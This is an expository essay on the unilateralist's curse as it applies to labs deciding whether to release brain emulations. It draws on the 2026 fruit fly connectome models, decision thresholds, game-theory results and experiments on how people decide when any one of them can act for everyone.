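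Saad describes the curse as a special case of negative externalities, meaning harms that one party imposes on others without their consent, and cautions that remedies for the curse do not reliably work for the wider class. Those remedies depend on shared goals, because a lab that wants the same thing as its peers has a reason to take their doubts seriously. If a lab is motivated by profit, something has to change the payoff, such as liability for what happens to the copies. Labs motivated by rivalry need some assurance that the others are also holding back. A lab that is unsure of its own motives could ask whether it would still favour release if a competitor got the credit and the money.

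### When two labs have to act together

Sometimes no single lab can release an emulation, but any two can, for example because each has solved enough of the problem that two together could assemble a working one. Saad describes a case with this structure, in which no single advocate can start an AI rights movement but any two can. Most of the advocates see that it is too early for the movement, but two disagree and start it. A group in which no member can act alone can therefore still be subject to a more general version of the unilateralist's curse.

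The table extends the five-lab model to every possible requirement. The middle column again applies if release is worth −1, and the last column applies if it is worth +1.

| Labs that must favour release | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release fails |
|---|---|---|
| any one | 58% | 0.01% |
| any two | 18% | 0.3% |
| any three | 3% | 3% |
| any four | 0.3% | 18% |
| all five | 0.01% | 58% |

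Requiring a second lab to agree to a release removes about two thirds of the risk while giving up almost none of the benefits. But this protection weakens as the number of labs grows. With ten labs, the chance that at least two favour a harmful release is 49%, and with twenty it is 85%. A lab that relies on this requirement should therefore check how many other labs could agree to the release.

Suppose instead that only two labs have the missing pieces: one has the only complete wiring map of a mouse, and the other has the only recordings good enough to fit the model. A harmful release then happens only if both labs misjudge it, which has a 2.5% chance, but there is a 29% chance that at least one lab blocks a good release, so the labs should worry more about spoiling a good release than about making a harmful one.

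This arrangement is fragile because each lab can publish its own piece. The lab with the wiring map may publish first, and it may be right that the map alone is harmless. But once the map is public, the lab with the recordings can release an emulation without anyone's agreement, and so can anyone it gives the recordings to. Publishing the map therefore turns a joint decision into a unilateral one, even though neither lab has released an emulation.

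### The fly models of 2026

Something like this has already happened with the fruit fly. On 8 March 2026 Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, announced that it had joined a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with 91% "behavior accuracy". Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and was working on a rich environment for the fly. Anders Sandberg, one of the three philosophers who named the unilateralist's curse, was among the advisers Andregg thanked.

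Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account and did not repeat the 91% figure. In Eon's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then continues to the food and eats. The brain is the 2024 Berkeley model, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, worked on the project. Every 15 milliseconds, the software sends signals from the simulated senses to the brain and uses the activity of a few output neurons to direct the body. A real fly has more than a thousand such neurons. The body's controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain does little more than steer, start and stop. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects movement. The fly also has a visual system, but Eon describes its activity as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects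 behaviour.

By the field's definitions, this is a simulation with some realistic wiring, not an emulation. It is still useful for practising the checks because Eon shared only part of it. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company put the code for the brain on the software-sharing site GitHub but had not released the connection to the body, which was the new part.

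Any competent team could have built an embodied fly, so Eon would have been wrong to count itself as the only party able to release one. Eon's own account describes the project as an integration of components that other groups had already published. The wiring, the brain model, the visual model and the body had all appeared in scientific papers in 2024, though none of those groups had released an embodied fly.

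The number of people who might try rose sharply in September. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* on the 3rd, maps the male fly's wiring, including the nerve cord that links the brain to the legs and wings. The map took ten years and 44 person-years of manual correction, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Two days after publication, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, had a model based on the map flying in the game Minecraft, using only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for help.

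Others followed within days. By the following Monday, engineers were training the map to play Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In the Doom version, each frame of the game affects the model's sensory neurons, and injuries to the player's character send a reinforcement signal to two dopamine cells, according to its developer in PCWPlus' *A Google lemodellezte egy gyümölcslégy agyát, és tudjátok, mit csinál most?*. Webb's *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) reports hundreds of demonstrations by the end of the month, including a virtual fly on the user's desktop that combines the wiring with a modelled body. About six months after Eon held back its link between brain and body, hobbyists were building their own, many of them crude, though Eon had chosen much of its own link by hand.

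By September, the map had been available for eleven months. HHMI Janelia had made the data and the tools for using them free to researchers worldwide in October 2025. The publicity had changed since then, and probably also the help available from AI. A lab that counted likely rebuilders in the spring by looking at who was already using the data would have missed almost everyone who turned up in the autumn.

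Some people found the results disturbing. 新智元 quotes a commenter who felt sorry for a simulated fly that could smell nothing, and Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly, the virtual brains are not conscious, and most of the demonstrations show less than they seem to. The creator of a virtual fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said it was overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, people attached a flexible artificial network to the wiring or adjusted the wiring by training, so the fly's own circuits might contribute very little. Getting an intact wiring map to turn sensation into action remains a research problem.

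These technical points are good evidence that the models are not copies of a fly. They bear less directly on consciousness, because a poor copy of a fly could in principle still feel something. But nobody has given a positive reason to think that these models do, and the simulated fly's behaviour in a game is no evidence of how it feels, because that behaviour mostly reflects an added network. Mineault's flat denial and Andregg's "nobody does" were about similar systems, built from a wiring map and very simple neurons. The model of the unilateralist's curse would predict such a gap when people judge a hard question separately.

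Several of the conditions for the curse therefore held. Many people could act without anyone's permission, nobody could recall the data once they were public, and informed people disagreed about whether the models could have experiences. The condition of shared goals held only in part. The scientists wanted to advance neuroscience and many hobbyists wanted to have fun, but Mineault also reports people launching cryptocurrencies to exploit the craze. The condition of a large effect on others clearly looks weakest, since the models harmed no one if Mineault is right.

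There is also no sign that a majority opposed release. Webb felt a "moral queasiness" about the games, and worried that people who do not respect a fly's wiring will be no more careful with a cat's or a baby's. But Webb thought the fly's wiring unlikely to be sentient, accepted being "the outlier", and did not want the experiments to stop. The evidence points towards broad approval, but it is thin, because nobody seems to have polled the scientists who made the map and people with doubts may have kept quiet.

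In the five-lab model, about 95% of harmful releases go against the majority's judgment if the harm is as large as a lab's typical error. The figure falls to 55% when the harm is a tenth of that size, because nearly half the labs then think release would do good. The lack of visible opposition to the fly map is therefore decent evidence that the curse did not cause a seriously harmful release, but much weaker evidence that it did not cause a slightly harmful one. If the scientists had voted, they would probably have published the map anyway. If publication turns out to be a mistake because the map becomes the main ingredient of an emulation that can suffer, most of the field will have made that mistake.

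## Deciding alone and how far to discount one's own judgement

A lab may know that others hold emulations but be unable to consult them, perhaps because it doesn't know who they are or doesn't want to reveal that it has one too. It then has only its own estimate of the value of release and a rough idea of how many others could act. Bostrom and colleagues argue that sufficiently rational parties can manage the curse even then, by asking how much to trust their estimate in the one situation where their choice matters.

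### The decisive case

Suppose a lab is one of four with the same mouse emulation, and it mildly favours release. If any of the other three is going to release, the emulation will end up online whatever this lab does. Its choice affects the outcome only if none of the others would release. In that case, three equally competent and well-meaning labs have considered the question and decided against release, which is evidence that this lab's estimate of the value of release is too high.

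The lab should therefore decide as if it knew that the others were holding back, whether or not it believes they are. If one of them releases anyway, the lab's own decision changes nothing, so the assumption does no harm.

Economists recommend the same reasoning to bidders in auctions. Winning would mean that everyone else had valued the prize less, so bidders can avoid the winner's curse by considering what the prize would be worth in that case and bidding less than it seems to be worth. This is called bid shading, and people tend to do too little of it. In one experiment that *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses, the average bid was 3.78, while fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.00.

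In *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, Saad adds that being alone in favouring release is also evidence about a lab's competence. Such a lab is more likely to be careless, and careless labs' releases tend to be worse.

### How high to set the bar

A lab needs to know how good release must look before it should act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold for a simple case. They assume that the true values of possible initiatives follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so before anyone studies the question, release is as likely to do good as harm. The labs' errors are again independent with a variance of 1. Every lab knows all this and how many labs hold the emulation, and all use the same threshold. A lab releases the emulation if its estimate is above the threshold and otherwise keeps it private.

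The best threshold is the one that gives the best average outcome for everyone. At that point, a lab whose estimate falls exactly on the threshold expects release to be worth nothing in the decisive case:

E(V∗ | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T) = 0

The threshold is zero for a single holder, 0.54 for two and about 1 for four. The table adds the threshold for ten holders, which follows from the same equation, and shows how often the rule would fail if release were worth −1 or +1.

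| Holders | Release only if the estimate exceeds | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release fails | Harmful release if every lab uses a threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 12% | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9% | 6% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6% | 3% | 82% |

A lab whose estimate is 0.8 should release the emulation if it is the only holder. An estimate that far above average is probably partly luck, and under these assumptions the lab should halve it, but the resulting 0.4 is still positive. If the lab has the same evidence about the mouse but is one of four holders, it should keep the emulation private, because 0.8 is below the threshold of 1. Its choice matters only if the other three labs don't release, which means their estimates are all below 1. Taking that into account lowers the expected value of release from 0.4 to about −0.06.

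When labs take their estimates at face value, each new holder adds to the risk of a harmful release. With the right thresholds, both harmful releases and missed beneficial ones become rarer as the group grows, because only a lab with unusually strong evidence acts, and a larger group is more likely to include such a lab when release is a good idea. Averaged over all possible releases, the value achieved is 0.28 with one lab, 0.23 with four labs that ignore the curse, and 0.33 with four that use the threshold. If the four could pool their estimates, they would achieve 0.36, so labs can get most of the available improvement without any contact.

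Value is measured in units of a lab's typical error, so the rule for four holders amounts to releasing only if the estimated benefit exceeds that error. This holds up fairly well when the assumptions change. If the errors were twice as large as the spread of true values, the threshold for four holders would rise to about 1.9, still close to the typical error, which would then be 2.

The rule is much more sensitive to what the other labs do. Suppose the other three release whenever their estimates are above zero. If they all hold back, their estimates must all be negative, which is much stronger evidence against release than learning that they are all below 1. A careful lab should then release only if its own estimate exceeds about 2.5, so it would almost never release. If the other three would never release, the careful lab learns nothing about the mouse from their inaction and should go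 back to a threshold of zero.

### When every lab reasons this way

In the last case, a lab might reason that if no other lab would release, they must all have evidence against release, so it should hold back too. But the other labs can reason the same way, and might hold back even if all their evidence favoured release. Their decision to hold back would then give this lab no reason to distrust its own evidence. If it therefore releases, the others will do so by the same reasoning, and a decision to hold back becomes informative again.

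*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* resolves this with game theory. It adapts an argument about juries from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When a jury must be unanimous to convict, a single juror can prevent a conviction, much as a single lab can release an emulation. A juror's vote therefore matters only if all the others vote guilty, and a juror with doubts may vote guilty too, because so many others seem convinced. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury.

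In the version for labs, release is equally likely to be good or bad, and each lab receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right with probability *a*. In the first case, a harmful release is as bad as a missed good one. The aim is to find which strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no lab can improve the expected outcome by changing only its own strategy.

Following one's own signal is not an equilibrium if there are three or more labs. Suppose everyone else does so, and consider a lab with a favourable signal. In the decisive case, the other n − 1 labs must all have received unfavourable signals. One of these cancels out the lab's own signal, which leaves n − 2 pointing the other way. The probability that release is good is then:

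1 / (1 + (a / (1 − a))^(n − 2))

Suppose that signals are 75% accurate and that, before any signals arrive, acting is as likely to be right as wrong. If only one lab's signal favours acting, the probability that this signal is right is 25% with three labs, less than 4% with five, and less than one in a million with fifteen. The lab should therefore ignore its signal and stay silent.

It need not be an equilibrium for every lab to withhold release either. If the other fourteen labs never release, a lab with a favourable signal has only that signal as evidence, which gives release a 75% chance of being good. If a harmful release is as bad as a missed opportunity, the lab should release. Withholding is stable only if a harmful release is so much worse that the labs need more than 75% confidence to act, for example 90%.

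With equal stakes, there is an equilibrium between these extremes in which labs randomise. A lab with an unfavourable signal never releases, and a lab with a favourable signal releases with some probability *r*. If release is good, another lab stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75*r*, and if it is bad, with probability 1 − 0.25*r*. For fifteen labs, *r* must satisfy:

3 × (1 − 0.75r)^14 = (1 − 0.25r)^14

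The 3 on the left represents the lab's own signal, which makes release three times as likely to be good as bad. The powers represent the evidence that none of the other fourteen labs releases. When the two sides are equal, that evidence exactly offsets the lab's own signal, so the lab is indifferent between releasing and holding back. The solution is about 0.145, so each lab with a favourable signal releases about 15% of the time.

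As a group, the labs then release a harmful emulation about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their signals. They miss a good release about 18% of the time, which labs following their signals would almost never do. Adding more labs changes these error rates only slightly, and they settle at about 42% and 19%. The accuracy of the signals matters much more. With very many labs, the rates are 24% and 8% if the signals are 90% accurate, and 56% and 30% if they are 60% accurate.

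How often a lab should release also depends on the stakes. Suppose the fifteen labs, with 75% accurate signals, think release is worthwhile only if it has at least a 70% chance of being good. Each lab with a favourable signal should then release only 3.5% of the time. The chance that a harmful release goes ahead falls to 12%, but the group misses two thirds of the good ones.

These results are better than naive labs' results but still poor. If good and bad releases are equally likely and the stakes are equal, the fifteen rational labs err about 30% of the time, while one lab deciding for everyone would err only 25% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that a majority vote would do far better than either.

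The threshold rule gave more encouraging results because its labs know how strong their evidence is. A lab with a yes-or-no signal cannot tell how convincing a favourable signal is, so the group can reduce the number of releases only if labs decide at random whether to act on one. A lab with a graded estimate can release only when the case is strong. A real lab would therefore do well to estimate how good release would be, and how wrong that estimate could be, before it decides.

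### Labs that think alike

In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considers agents who have the same values and kinds of evidence and cannot communicate. He proves that the best strategy they can all share is always a Nash equilibrium. But if that strategy involves randomising, a single agent can change its odds without making the expected outcome better or worse.

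Suppose one of the fifteen labs decides to release whenever its signal is favourable, while the others still release on only 15% of favourable signals. Harmful releases rise from 43% to 55% and missed good releases fall from 18% to 5%, so the average error stays at 30%. The lab might conclude that it may as well follow its signal. But if the other fourteen labs have the same training and arguments, they may well reach the same conclusion, and harmful releases would go back up to 99%.

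Saad thinks reasoning from the decisive case is broadly right but may need qualifying when, as here, choices make a difference jointly and one party's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. In the decisive case, the lab treats the others' behaviour as fixed and asks what its own choice adds. But if the other labs reason as it does, it is in effect choosing for all of them. It should then ask which rule it would want every similar lab to follow, and keep to that rule even when breaking it alone seems harmless. Bostrom and colleagues already choose their thresholds this way, looking for the one that works best when everyone uses it.

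A shared rule can still prevent the best outcome, which sometimes requires similar parties to act differently. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) generalise Armstrong's result in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. Their example is two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If both taxis must follow the same rule, the best they can do is toss a coin, and half the time they both go to the same place. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, but they would do better if each always served a different group. Likewise, the fifteen labs would reduce their average error from 30% to 25% by letting one of them decide, but they cannot choose that lab without contacting each other.

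### Being first as a sign of being early

Most labs will decide when to release an emulation rather than whether to release it at all. They might wait, for example, until researchers have better tests for whether an emulated animal can suffer. Saad points out that reasoning from the decisive case works here too. Being the first to release is evidence that a lab has released too early, and the further ahead of the others it is, the stronger that evidence. A lab needs to discount its judgement less when it chooses a later date, closer to when it expects others to release.

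Suppose there is a best date for release and five labs estimate it independently, with a typical error of two years. If each lab releases on the date it thinks best, the first release will come 2.3 years too early on average, or 3.1 years with ten labs. The five labs could correct for this by each adding 2.3 years to their preferred date. The first release would then be on time on average, and its timing would vary less than if a single lab had chosen alone.

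This correction treats releasing a year too early as no worse than releasing a year too late. A lab deciding whether to release emulations has reason to correct further, because it cannot undo an early release.

Waiting would be more informative if labs could see one another decide. In the usual model of an English auction, the price rises and everyone sees when a rival drops out. According to *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), a 1996 experiment found that bidders used this information to overcome most of the winner's curse. The paper contrasts this with a "silent" auction, in which rivals drop out unseen. The situation of labs with private emulations resembles the silent auction. Several years without a release could mean that others with emulations have decided against it, or that nobody else has one.

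### Unknown numbers of holders

A lab's threshold for release depends on how many others could release the emulation, so a lab that does not know this number cannot simply look up its threshold. It should not use the average number of holders either, because its decision matters only if nobody else releases, which is more likely when there are fewer other holders.

Suppose every holder thinks it equally likely that it is alone or that it is one of four. The best threshold would be 0 if it were alone and 1 if it were one of four. Under this uncertainty, the best threshold is only about 0.25, not the midpoint of 0.5, because supposing that nobody else would release raises a holder's chance of being alone from 50% to about 80%. Lauermann and Speit (2023) find a similar effect in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*. When bidders do not know how many rivals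 they have, a "winner's blessing" can arise at low bids, since someone who wins with a low bid probably had little competition.

A lab that wants to release could easily use this argument as an excuse, because it has a motive to believe it is alone. Labs also tend to undercount holders. If there are four holders but each thinks there are only two, they will use a threshold of 0.54, and a release worth −1 will go ahead about 22% of the time, compared with 9% if they had counted correctly. If each thinks there are ten, that risk falls to 2%, but they will miss a release worth +1 about 23% of the time instead of 6%. A lab that considers a harmful release much worse than a missed opportunity should therefore prefer to overcount.

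### Different starting points and different values

The threshold rule also assumes that all the labs have the same prior, meaning the same view, before they see any evidence, of how good release is likely to be. This assumption matters more in debates about disagreement. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if rational people have the same prior, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) proves a comparable result for actions. If parties would do the same thing given the same information, and their decision rules are consistent in a certain way, they cannot make different choices when those choices are common knowledge.

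If the theorem applied to labs, they would all reach the same estimate, and no lab would be more optimistic than the rest. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that it helps much in practice. Labs may well have different priors, and it is difficult to make everyone's honest probabilities common knowledge. A lab that cannot contact the others clearly lacks this common knowledge. For this lab, the theorem is mainly a reason to take disagreement seriously, because disagreement between people who know each other's views must come from different priors or faulty reasoning.

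Different priors change the thresholds for release but don't remove the need for them. Suppose the labs initially believe that releases are worth −0.5 on average, perhaps because an emulation's copies could suffer for a very long time. A lone holder should then release only if its estimate exceeds 0.5, and one of four holders only if its estimate exceeds 1.25. If only the other labs are pessimistic from the start, their decision not to release is weaker evidence against releasing, since they might have held back even after seeing fairly good news. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that dropping the assumption of identical priors does not justify the naive strategy of following one's own signal, especially when signals are accurate. The size of the discount is open to dispute, but a lab would need unusual beliefs about the others to justify applying none.

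One such belief is that the others want something different. *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (Chen, Nguyen and Shum, 2026) studies auctions in which bidders may want different things. For example, a cosmetics brand that wants to reach women and a beer brand that wants to reach men bid to show an advertisement to the same internet user, without knowing the user's gender. If the cosmetics brand wins, the beer brand probably had evidence that the user was a woman, so winning is good news. In the paper's model with two bidders, winning is bad news only when the bidders are more likely than not to want the same thing.

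A lab should therefore learn mainly from holders who share its goals and have not released their emulations. If a company keeps its emulation private to protect its profits, that decision is little evidence about whether release would do good. The company still counts as a holder because it could change its mind, but the lab should raise its threshold for release less for this company than for a holder who studied the mouse's welfare and decided to wait.

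### When the value of release is not a number

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can follow the exact rule, partly because value can rarely be expressed as a single, easily compared number. A lab might have to weigh faster research on epilepsy against the possible suffering of a million copies of a mouse, and two of its scientists might disagree about whether the net value is 0.8 or −50.

The signal model requires less than this. A lab must judge how likely release is to do good and how sure it would want to be before releasing. It must still compare the stakes, but it doesn't need a precise value for each. Saad suggests even rougher measures for parties who cannot consult others, such as requiring more confidence or a larger expected benefit than usual, or tolerating less risk. He acknowledges that these give little guidance on how strict to be.

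A lab could also reason about the decisive case without any numbers. It could write down its reasons for release, then suppose that three equally capable labs have read them and still decided to wait. If it knows something important that they probably do not, such as the result of an unpublished test for distress, it has some reason to trust its own view. If its argument consists of public facts and a favourable judgement about them, the other labs have probably considered and rejected the same argument.

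Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that many fields do not need individuals to reason so carefully. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for development, even if competing researchers might not, because many later stages are meant to catch dangerous drugs. Society can even benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with small chances of disaster, weak regulation and new technologies.

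By those criteria, a lab about to release an emulation of a mouse or a person has good reason to discount its own judgement. A first release could meet all three, and nobody would catch the mistake at a later stage. The case for discounting is weaker for a worm emulation, if few people think it can suffer, and for a paper that other scientists will check before anyone builds on it.

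## How people decide when one person can act for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues doubted that real people could work out how far to discount their own judgement. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with another 847, in which people faced that problem. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and laypeople played games for money. In every case, the people who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it, and they usually acted too often.

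### A game with two boxes

Baldava's *Unilateralist* recreates the game from the fifth experiment as a computer simulation. A prize is in box A or box B, with equal probability. Each player first chooses a threshold, the confidence they would need to open box B. Each then receives a private tip that names one of the boxes and has a stated accuracy, equally likely to be any whole number from 51% to 100%. The group opens box A by default, but must open box B if even one player has a tip for box B whose accuracy reaches their threshold. Opening box B corresponds to releasing an emulation, and opening box A to keeping it private.

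A player with a 76% tip for box B would be right to open it if playing alone. If there are ten players, all with a threshold of 76%, that player's decision changes the outcome only when none of the other nine has a strong enough tip for box B. In that case, the chance that the prize is there is only about 4%. With three players, it is about 54%.

The table compares the thresholds people chose with the threshold that would win most often if everyone used it. The chosen thresholds are Baldava's approximations of the study's data. The best thresholds and error rates follow from the rules of the game.

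| Players | Best threshold | Typical choice, 1-cent prize | Typical choice, $1 prize | Box B wrongly opened, best threshold | Box B wrongly opened, 1-cent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 80% | 19% | 17% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 80% | 12% | 45% |
| 40 | 96% | 77% | 81% | 6% | 89% |

The error rates are for cases where the prize is in box A, so opening box B is a mistake. In a group of three, people did about as well as they could. But they barely adjusted for larger groups. The best threshold rises by 22 percentage points between three players and forty, while the threshold people typically chose rose by only about one.

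The stakes had a larger effect. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar raised the typical threshold by about four points. But the best threshold is the same for both prizes, because the group loses the same prize whichever box it wrongly opens.

One player deciding for everyone would open the wrong box 25% of the time. With the typical threshold for a one-cent prize, ten players would do so 23% of the time, so their nine extra tips would barely help, and forty players would do so 45% of the time. With the best thresholds, ten players would open the wrong box 11% of the time and forty players 5%. The real results would be worse than the typical thresholds suggest, because people's choices varied greatly and the least cautious player has the most influence. If Baldava's estimate of this variation is right, ten players would wrongly open box B 54% of the time instead of 45%.

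### Two mistakes that partly cancel out

Lewis and colleagues explain their results by two opposing tendencies. People often act when their information makes acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others may know more, and this produces the unilateralist's curse. But people also dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to act even when acting looks worthwhile. The first tendency is usually stronger.

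Fear of responsibility reduces over-acting when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high. The game suggests that the group has to be small because larger groups need much more extra caution. Three players need only a little, which a dislike of blame can provide. With a one-cent prize, players in groups of ten typically set their threshold 13 points too low, and raising the prize to a dollar closed only about a third of that gap.

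Caution that comes from fear of blame can also go too far. With three players and a dollar prize, the typical threshold of 80% is above the best one. The players would wrongly open box B only 11% of the time, but would miss a prize in it 27% of the time, compared with 17% at the best threshold. In other experiments, people accepted a plainly worse outcome to avoid responsibility. In *Not taking responsibility* (2017), participants who were asked which of two equally deserving people should receive a reward preferred to throw it away. A lab could similarly keep a beneficial emulation private because nobody wants to be responsible for releasing it.

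Relying on this fear to prevent harmful releases would be risky. *Higher-order risk preferences in social settings* reviews experiments on whether people take fewer risks when someone else's money is also at stake. Of two studies that used the same investment task, one found more risk-taking and the other found less. Several studies with other tasks found no significant difference. These experiments did not isolate the fear of being the only person to blame, so they do not contradict Lewis and colleagues. But they suggest that responsibility for others does not reliably make people careful.

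Sharing a decision may also weaken the fear. In experiments by Reuben, an economist at New York University Abu Dhabi, people sent more antisocial messages when they had a partner. They thought this was more acceptable and felt less guilty, but only if the partner took an active part in the decision. Two labs releasing an emulation together, or a committee voting for release, might therefore hesitate less than one director acting alone, even with no better evidence.

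### Juries and oil companies

Jury experiments test the same kind of reasoning. Under a unanimity rule, acquittal corresponds to releasing an emulation, because any one juror can force it. Suppose six jurors each have a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and each votes accordingly. They would convict an innocent defendant less than 0.1% of the time, but they would also acquit a guilty one 88% of the time. Rational jurors would compensate by voting guilty more readily, so Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted that juries could convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under majority rule.

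Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, found instead that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under the unanimity rule than under majority rule. This means that acquittal, which any one juror could impose under the unanimity rule, remained common.

This could happen even if the jurors considered the other votes. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain the results with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options are close in value. If each of six jurors has a 5% chance of voting to acquit by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 26%, and one vote is enough to change the outcome. Likewise, even if every lab in a group understood the curse, one could still release a harmful emulation because it applied the rule badly.

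In theory, it should make no difference whether jurors vote at the same time or one after another, a result that *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* credits to Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione. A rational juror already reasons as if their own vote will decide the verdict, so watching the others vote adds little. Real people seem to find that situation harder to imagine than to see, as in the auctions where bidders largely avoided the winner's curse once they could watch their rivals drop out.

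The most encouraging evidence comes from experienced bidders. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) compared companies' bids in American offshore oil lease auctions between 1954 and 1970 with the value of the oil and gas that each tract turned out to hold. On average, companies bid less than they could expect a tract to be worth, and they bid less aggressively when there were more than six potential bidders. The data did not fit a model in which companies ignored what winning would reveal about their rivals' estimates. Earlier lease studies gave a less favourable picture.

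The companies had strong reasons to learn. Six companies would typically share the cost of a seismic survey of one area, about $12 million, and each might then spend up to another $1 million studying the most promising tracts. Even with the same data, their geologists often disagreed about where the oil was. But the winner could drill to find out whether it had been right, and the government held auctions regularly enough for companies to apply what they learned. Labs would have far fewer chances to learn this way.

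Even these companies overbid on tracts with six or fewer potential bidders, because they overestimated the tracts' value. But in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, caution did the most good in small groups. This may be because an oil company loses mainly its own money on a dry well, so it has less reason to fear being blamed for harming others. If so, a lab that thinks it has few rivals should not assume that it will be careful, because that depends partly on whether its staff feel responsible for what happens to the emulation.

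### From a one-dollar prize to an emulation

Players in the box game know how many people can act, how accurate each tip is, and that the prize is equally likely to be in either box. A lab would lack this kind of information. If people fail to adjust for the size of the group when they know it, they will probably also fail when they have to guess how many other labs have the emulation. The scenario studies are closer to a lab's position because their participants include AI researchers and people whose jobs involve serious decisions. But these participants only say what they would do, and nothing depends on their answers. A lab would have more time, more advisers and more reason to get the decision right, and none of these experiments measures how much that would help.

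The games also leave out most of a lab's motives. All the players want to find the prize, and none of them gains fame by opening box B. A lab that releases the first mouse emulation could gain reputation and funding, while a lab that quietly decides against release gets no credit. *I Choose For You* (2026) describes an experiment by Christine Exley in which people became less willing to give money to a charity when the amount it would receive was riskier. Exley concluded that they were using risk as an excuse for selfishness. Similarly, uncertainty about whether an emulation can suffer is a reason to be careful, but a lab that stands to gain from release might give the possible suffering little weight because nobody can prove it.

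The effect of blame is harder to predict. A lab that puts its name on a release might expect to be blamed if things go badly, as the players in a small group with a large prize would. But people won't blame the lab for harm they don't know about, such as the suffering of mouse emulations on strangers' computers if nobody recognises the signs. Fear of blame may therefore make labs more careful about visible harms, such as a security breach, than about the emulation's welfare.

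In a list of publications, Caviola gives the study the subtitle *Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning*, which suggests that good motives would not solve the problem. A lab with no financial incentive to release an emulation would still need to check its reasoning.

### Warning signs in a lab's own discussions

The experiments suggest some signs that a lab is about to make one of these mistakes, although nobody has tested them on real labs. The clearest is that the lab ignores the number of other holders when it decides. Someone at the lab could ask what it would do if it were the only holder, and what it would do if there were twenty others. If the answers are the same and the case for release is not overwhelming, the lab is probably behaving like the players whose thresholds hardly changed between groups of three and forty. A decision to release is especially suspect when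 the benefits only narrowly outweigh the harms, because people in the experiments acted too readily in such cases.

Another bad sign is when a lab applies doubt to only one side of a decision. It might disregard the emulation's possible pain because the science of consciousness is unsettled, but count the full benefit of an epilepsy treatment that is also uncertain. To check for this bias, the lab could list the main benefits and harms with a rough probability for each, and ask whether it would accept the same standard of evidence if the conclusion were less profitable.

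A lab inclined to hold back should also ask whether it would release the emulation if it could do so anonymously. If it would, it is more worried about blame than harm, and its caution may disappear once someone else agrees to share the responsibility. So if a plan no longer seems too risky after a second lab joins, the first lab should ask what new evidence its partner brought.

Finally, a lab should not take silence in a meeting for agreement. In *Paternalism in Groups*, Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and Kölle (2023) studied people who could interfere with someone else's choices. Many who interfered when deciding alone were reluctant to suggest it in a group, a reluctance also visible in the groups' chat logs. Stopping colleagues from releasing an emulation is a different kind of interference, but it may be just as awkward to propose. If several scientists oppose release in private notes but none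 of them objects at the meeting, the notes are better evidence of what they think.

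## Consultation, deference and voting among labs

Besides discounting its own estimate, a lab that can contact other holders can ask what they think, or even accept a decision it disagrees with. Bostrom and colleagues call the first approach collective deliberation and the second moral deference. They did not have brain emulations in mind, so the versions for labs are adaptations. Most of the error rates come from applying their model to five labs considering a release worth −1.

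### Asking and reviewing

The easiest step is for a lab to ask the other labs before acting on a favourable estimate. In a variant of the main example in *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, the tenth organisation first asks the other nine, learns why they all expect its political campaign to backfire, and drops the plan. Nine unexplained objections would suggest that a lab is wrong, but the lab may learn from the others' reasons what it missed, such as a welfare test that another lab ran and never published.

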